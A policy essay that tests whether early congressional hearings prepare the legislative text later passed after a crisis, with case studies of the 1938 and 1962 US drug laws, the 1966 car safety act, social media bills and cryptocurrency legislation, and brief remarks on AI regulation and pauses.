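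Section 230 is most useful as a warning about laws that protect an industry. If legislators gave AI developers a liability shield or banned state AI laws, companies would probably build their businesses around that protection and later defend it. An expiry date would make the companies seek renewal, instead of leaving critics to find the votes for repeal. AI developers are already far richer than online services were in 1995, so a protective law could be hard to change from the start.

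The DNA scientists' pause is the precedent that advocates of an AI pause would most like to repeat. It covered only certain experiments, and the scientists who asked for it also called for a conference to work out how to resume. Most of them were academics, but money was already involved. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Genentech started up in 1976 to commercialize it. When the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, far more money was at stake and there was no agreed test for when to speed up again. Each company would also need to trust that its rivals, including those in China, were slowing down too.

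## Technologies regulated after harm

American laws on medicines and cars have a reputation for passing only after people have died. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars commonly say new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. If so, early hearings would hardly matter. A more hopeful hypothesis is that early hearings rarely produce a law themselves, but prepare a text that legislators pass after a later crisis. Two drug laws, a car safety law and recent efforts to regulate social media and cryptocurrency provide a test of this hypothesis.

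### The poisoned medicine of 1937

In 1937 an American company could sell a new medicine without checking that it was safe. That September the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping Elixir Sulfanilamide, a raspberry-flavoured liquid form of a drug for streptococcal infections. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company's laboratory had tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The solvent, diethylene glycol, was poisonous. *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Lehnhard, 1973) puts the deaths at 107, and many of the dead were children.

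Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made. They could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it.

In 1933 Senator Royal Copeland of New York had introduced a bill to strengthen the old law, and committees held hearings on it and its successors in 1933, 1934 and 1935. By 1937 the two sides had settled most of their arguments, but Congress had still not passed a bill. President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after doctors in Oklahoma reported the first deaths.

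The Act's timing fits the hypothesis better than its content does. The Act's most important rule on medicines required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, and Congress added that rule because of the disaster. But the Act also regulated cosmetics and medical devices, allowed the government to set food standards and authorised factory inspections. The disaster gave Congress no particular reason to regulate cosmetics, and it did so because a broad bill was already pending.

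### Drug prices and thalidomide

Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, began hearings on the drug industry in 1959. He mainly wanted lower prices. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) describes a diabetes pill that cost its manufacturer, Upjohn, one cent to make and cost patients 14 cents. Upjohn's president testified that the company had based the price on competing treatments.

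The hearings also uncovered a problem Kefauver had not been looking for. A former drug company executive said that some medicines on the market did not work, FDA historian John Swann recalls in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. The 1938 Act required proof that a drug was safe, but not that it was effective.

After 17 months of hearings, Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961 that would have required proof of effectiveness and given the FDA control over drug advertising. It would also have forced companies to license their patented drugs to competitors after three years for an 8% fee. Manufacturers portrayed the bill as a communist attack on free enterprise. The American Medical Association, which depended heavily on drug advertising in its journal, argued that practising doctors should judge whether a medicine worked. Kefauver refused to remove any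 of the bill's provisions, and President Kennedy's administration stopped supporting it, according to Wilkening.

Meanwhile thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also recommended for morning sickness, was causing severe birth defects abroad. Swann estimates that it affected 8,000 to 10,000 babies worldwide, not counting an unknown number of stillbirths. About 17 of the babies were born in the United States, and the parents of about seven of them had obtained the drug overseas.

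The American total was small largely because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. She was using powers Congress created after the sulfanilamide deaths, but the law still let the manufacturer give the unapproved drug to more than 1,000 doctors for trials on their patients.

German authorities and doctors knew the cause by November 1961, but the discovery did not immediately help Kefauver. Helen Taussig, an American heart specialist who had seen the injured children in Europe, informed Congress in 1962, and a few short press reports attracted little attention. According to Capital & Main, Kefauver and his staff then gave Kelsey's story to The Washington Post, which put it on the front page on 15 July. The bill's supporters thus influenced when Americans found out about the disaster. Kennedy signed the Drug Amendments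 on 10 October, less than three months after the story ran.

Time's *New Drug Law* credited the thalidomide shock, not Kefauver's long investigation, with getting the law passed. The shock explains the law's timing but not its requirement to prove that drugs worked, since thalidomide was dangerous but seemed to work well as a sedative. That requirement, which became the law's most important provision, came from the investigation.

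Congress dropped the changes to patents and prices that Kefauver had originally set out to make. The crisis gave senators no new reason to support them, and the industry opposed them strongly. Congress has held more hearings on rising drug prices in every decade since, according to KFF Health News' *Talk About Déjà Vu*.

The new law also had drawbacks. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new single-ingredient drugs a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade afterwards, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Some of the missing drugs were probably ineffective, so this fall does not measure how many useful drugs were lost. But proving effectiveness takes time and money, and patients may have waited longer for some useful drugs.

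### General Motors and Ralph Nader

Motor vehicle accidents had killed about 1.5 million Americans by the end of 1964, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022). The federal government still set no safety standards for cars sold to the public. Manufacturers blamed drivers and roads. Ford had advertised a car with extra safety features in 1956, but it sold poorly, and the industry concluded that safety did not attract buyers.

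Congress first regulated the cars that the government bought. A 1964 law sponsored by Representative Kenneth Roberts of Alabama required safety standards for federal vehicles, and officials published the first set in June 1965. *The Changing Federal Role* (Federal Highway Administration, 2024) lists 17 features, including padded dashboards, dual brakes and impact-absorbing steering wheels. When Congress later asked for standards for all new cars, officials had a tested set to start from, and the new standards covered much of the same equipment.

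Senator Abraham Ribicoff, a Connecticut Democrat, opened exploratory hearings on traffic safety in March 1965. His subcommittee held 11 hearings in a year and questioned 46 witnesses. Ralph Nader, a lawyer who was writing a book on how carmakers resisted safer designs, served as an unpaid consultant to the subcommittee. His book, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, came out in November 1965 and singled out the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors car.

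General Motors had private detectives look for damaging information about Nader. They asked his friends and relatives about his politics, his private life and why he was unmarried. Weingroff (2021) recounts in *A Moment in Time* that two men followed him into a Senate office building in February 1966. When the subcommittee's staff director heard about it, he told Ribicoff, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed."

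James Roche, the president of General Motors, apologised at a televised hearing on 22 March 1966. President Johnson had sent Congress a proposal three weeks earlier, and both chambers strengthened it. The Senate passed the bill by 76 votes to 0, and Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September. The Act required federal safety standards for new cars and made manufacturers tell buyers about defects.

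General Motors' treatment of Nader thus did more to move Congress than the roughly 47,000 road deaths of the previous year. Besides preparing a text, the hearings helped turn the company's private investigation of Nader into a scandal by giving him a national audience and making Roche explain himself in public.

### Did the car law save lives?

Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from 5.50 in 1966 to 1.19 in 2024, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). But the rate had fallen faster before the 1966 Act, by about 4.2% a year from 1946 to 1961 (from 9.35 to 4.92), compared with about 3.6% a year in the 15 years after it. The rate rose between 1961 and 1966, so the law may have helped to restart the decline, but better roads and medical care also saved lives.

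The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, credited the legal changes with saving more than 3.5 million lives between 1966 and 2014. Government figures give almost exactly that number if one assumes the death rate would otherwise have stayed at its 1966 level. That assumption is very generous, because the rate had been falling for most of the century.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) produced a better estimate by studying the effects of the safety standards themselves. Its *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* puts the deaths prevented between 1968 and 2019 at more than 860,000. That is about a quarter of the advocates' figure, though the agency was assessing its own rules.

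### Twelve hearings on social media

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, first testified to Congress in April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on as many as 87 million of the site's users. From April 2018 to January 2024, the chief executives of Facebook (now Meta), Twitter (now X), Google or TikTok appeared at 12 congressional hearings. Lower-ranking executives and the heads of smaller platforms testified at others.

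| Date | Committee | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 (two hearings) | Senate Judiciary and Commerce, jointly; House Energy and Commerce | Privacy |
| September 2018 (two hearings) | Senate Intelligence; House Energy and Commerce | Foreign interference; moderation of posts |
| December 2018 | House Judiciary | Google's data collection and alleged political bias |
| October 2019 | House Financial Services | Facebook's planned digital currency |
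| July 2020 | House Judiciary subcommittee | Competition |
| October 2020 | Senate Commerce | Section 230 |
| November 2020 | Senate Judiciary | Moderation during the election |
| March 2021 | House Energy and Commerce subcommittees | Misinformation |
| March 2023 | House Energy and Commerce | TikTok, children and China |
| January 2024 | Senate Judiciary | Sexual exploitation of children |

Congress enacted three main laws on social media platforms in the seven years after Zuckerberg first testified, two of them in 2024. (This count excludes the 2018 limit on Section 230, which President Trump signed the day after the testimony but Congress had passed in March.) In April 2024, a law ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. The next month, the REPORT Act required platforms to report more kinds of child exploitation.

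The TikTok law has the clearest link to a hearing, since it came 13 months after the chief executive's poorly received testimony. But members had also received classified briefings on the app, and they attached the measure to a foreign aid package. The January 2024 hearing had less influence on the REPORT Act than the law's date suggests, because the Senate had already passed the bill in December 2023.

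The third law was the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. In October 2023 a classmate used AI to make fake nude images of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old Texan, and her family struggled for months to get them removed. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in June 2024, and President Trump signed it 19 months after the incident. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Free-speech groups warned that the deadline would lead platforms to delete lawful posts, but the House passed the bill 409 to 2.

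Broader bills stalled in the House. In July 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached the floor, partly because Californians objected that it would override their state's stronger law. The Kids Online Safety Act grew out of Senate hearings in 2021, at which the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen described the company's internal research on teenagers. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

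These bills are a problem for the hypothesis. The hearings had helped prepare a text, and there were many scandals, yet neither bill became law in those years. One reason is that the subject kept changing. A committee that heard about privacy one year might hear about election posts the next, so public anger rarely built up behind a single bill.

Members also disagreed about the remedy, even when they were equally angry with the witness. Many Republicans wanted platforms to delete less and many Democrats wanted them to delete more, as in the debate over Section 230. On privacy, the parties argued over state laws and whether individuals could sue. Companies lobbied against the broader bills, and civil-liberties groups worried that child-safety rules would restrict lawful speech. The TAKE IT DOWN Act avoided most of these disputes because it covered one kind of content that hardly anyone wanted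 to defend.

### The witness whose company collapsed

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, testified to three congressional committees between December 2021 and May 2022. He asked for federal regulation, as Sam Altman would a year later, and favoured a larger role for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees markets in futures and similar contracts.

In August 2022, Senators Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman, the leaders of the Senate Agriculture Committee, introduced a bill that would have given the commission authority over trading in digital commodities such as bitcoin. Bankman-Fried publicly supported the bill and discussed its wording with congressional staff. Others in the industry complained that the bill would favour large exchanges like his over decentralised trading software, which no single company runs.

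FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Bankman-Fried had misused about $8 billion of customers' money, and the company said it might have more than a million creditors. He was due to testify to the House again in December, but police in the Bahamas arrested him the evening before. In March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Most customers later became entitled to at least what their accounts were worth in dollars at the time of the bankruptcy, but they missed the large rise in cryptocurrency prices that followed.

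If the hypothesis were right, FTX's collapse should have led Congress to pass the bill. The bill was already written, and it would have required exchanges to protect customers' money and keep it separate from their own, which FTX had failed to do. Stabenow and Boozman argued that the collapse made the bill more necessary. But opponents called it Bankman-Fried's bill, and it lapsed in January 2023. The bill might not have prevented the losses, because FTX ran its main exchange from the Bahamas, mostly for customers outside the United States.

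If a company that helped write a bill later causes a crisis, even the bill's sensible provisions become harder to defend.

In 2025, Congress passed a law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. House members had been negotiating a bill since 2022, the year the stablecoin TerraUSD and a related token collapsed, wiping out about $40 billion in market value. A House committee approved a bill in July 2023, but the full House did not take it up. The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on 18 July 2025, requires issuers to hold at least a dollar of safe assets for each dollar of tokens.

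The law passed more than three years after TerraUSD collapsed, when the crisis had largely faded. The earlier drafting was useful, but the law passed mainly because the 2024 election produced a government friendlier to cryptocurrency. Political funds backed by cryptocurrency companies spent more than $130 million on that election, and the new president supported the industry.

### How well the hypothesis holds up

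| Case | Text before the crisis | Crisis and result | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, 1938 | Bill from 1933 | Law about 8 months after the first reported deaths | Good, though the main drug rule was new |
| Medicines, 1962 | Bill from 1961 | Law 11 months after doctors identified the cause | Good on effectiveness, poor on prices |
| Cars, 1966 | Standards for government cars from 1965 | Law about 6 months after the scandal broke | Partial, since the hearings helped create the scandal |
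| Social media | Privacy and child-safety bills from 2022 | Repeated scandals; neither bill passed by the end of 2024 | Poor |
| Cryptocurrency | Exchange bill from August 2022; stablecoin drafts | Exchange bill lapsed; stablecoin law followed an election | Poor |

The two drug laws support the hypothesis best. In both cases the public could see what had caused the harm, and an existing agency could take on the new powers. Having text already drafted mattered most for provisions that had little to do with the disaster. Legislators could probably have written a rule against untested poisons in a few weeks, but they would not have thought of regulating cosmetics or requiring proof of effectiveness. Provisions with powerful opponents, such as Kefauver's price measures, still failed.

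The three cases that fit the hypothesis better all date from before 1967. It is unclear whether the hypothesis works less well now because Congress is more divided or because social media and cryptocurrency are harder subjects.

These cases are a biased sample, like the famous accidents in essays on AI warning shots. When the FDA's commissioner called for new legislation in 1937, he noted that another drug, dinitrophenol, had already killed and blinded people. Congress had not passed the pending bill in response, and few people remember those deaths and injuries now.

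Laws that pass without a disaster are easy to miss. Between 1950 and 1952, a House committee under James Delaney of New York held long hearings on chemicals in food. It recommended that companies test such chemicals before using them. No disaster on the scale of sulfanilamide came between the hearings and the laws on pesticides in 1954 and food additives in 1958, but Lehnhard reports general agreement that the committee's work had an important influence on both.

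A fairer test would take every bill that received a hearing in a given period and compare how often bills passed with and without a crisis. Starting from disasters leaves out the bills that passed quietly and those whose supporters waited for a crisis that never came.
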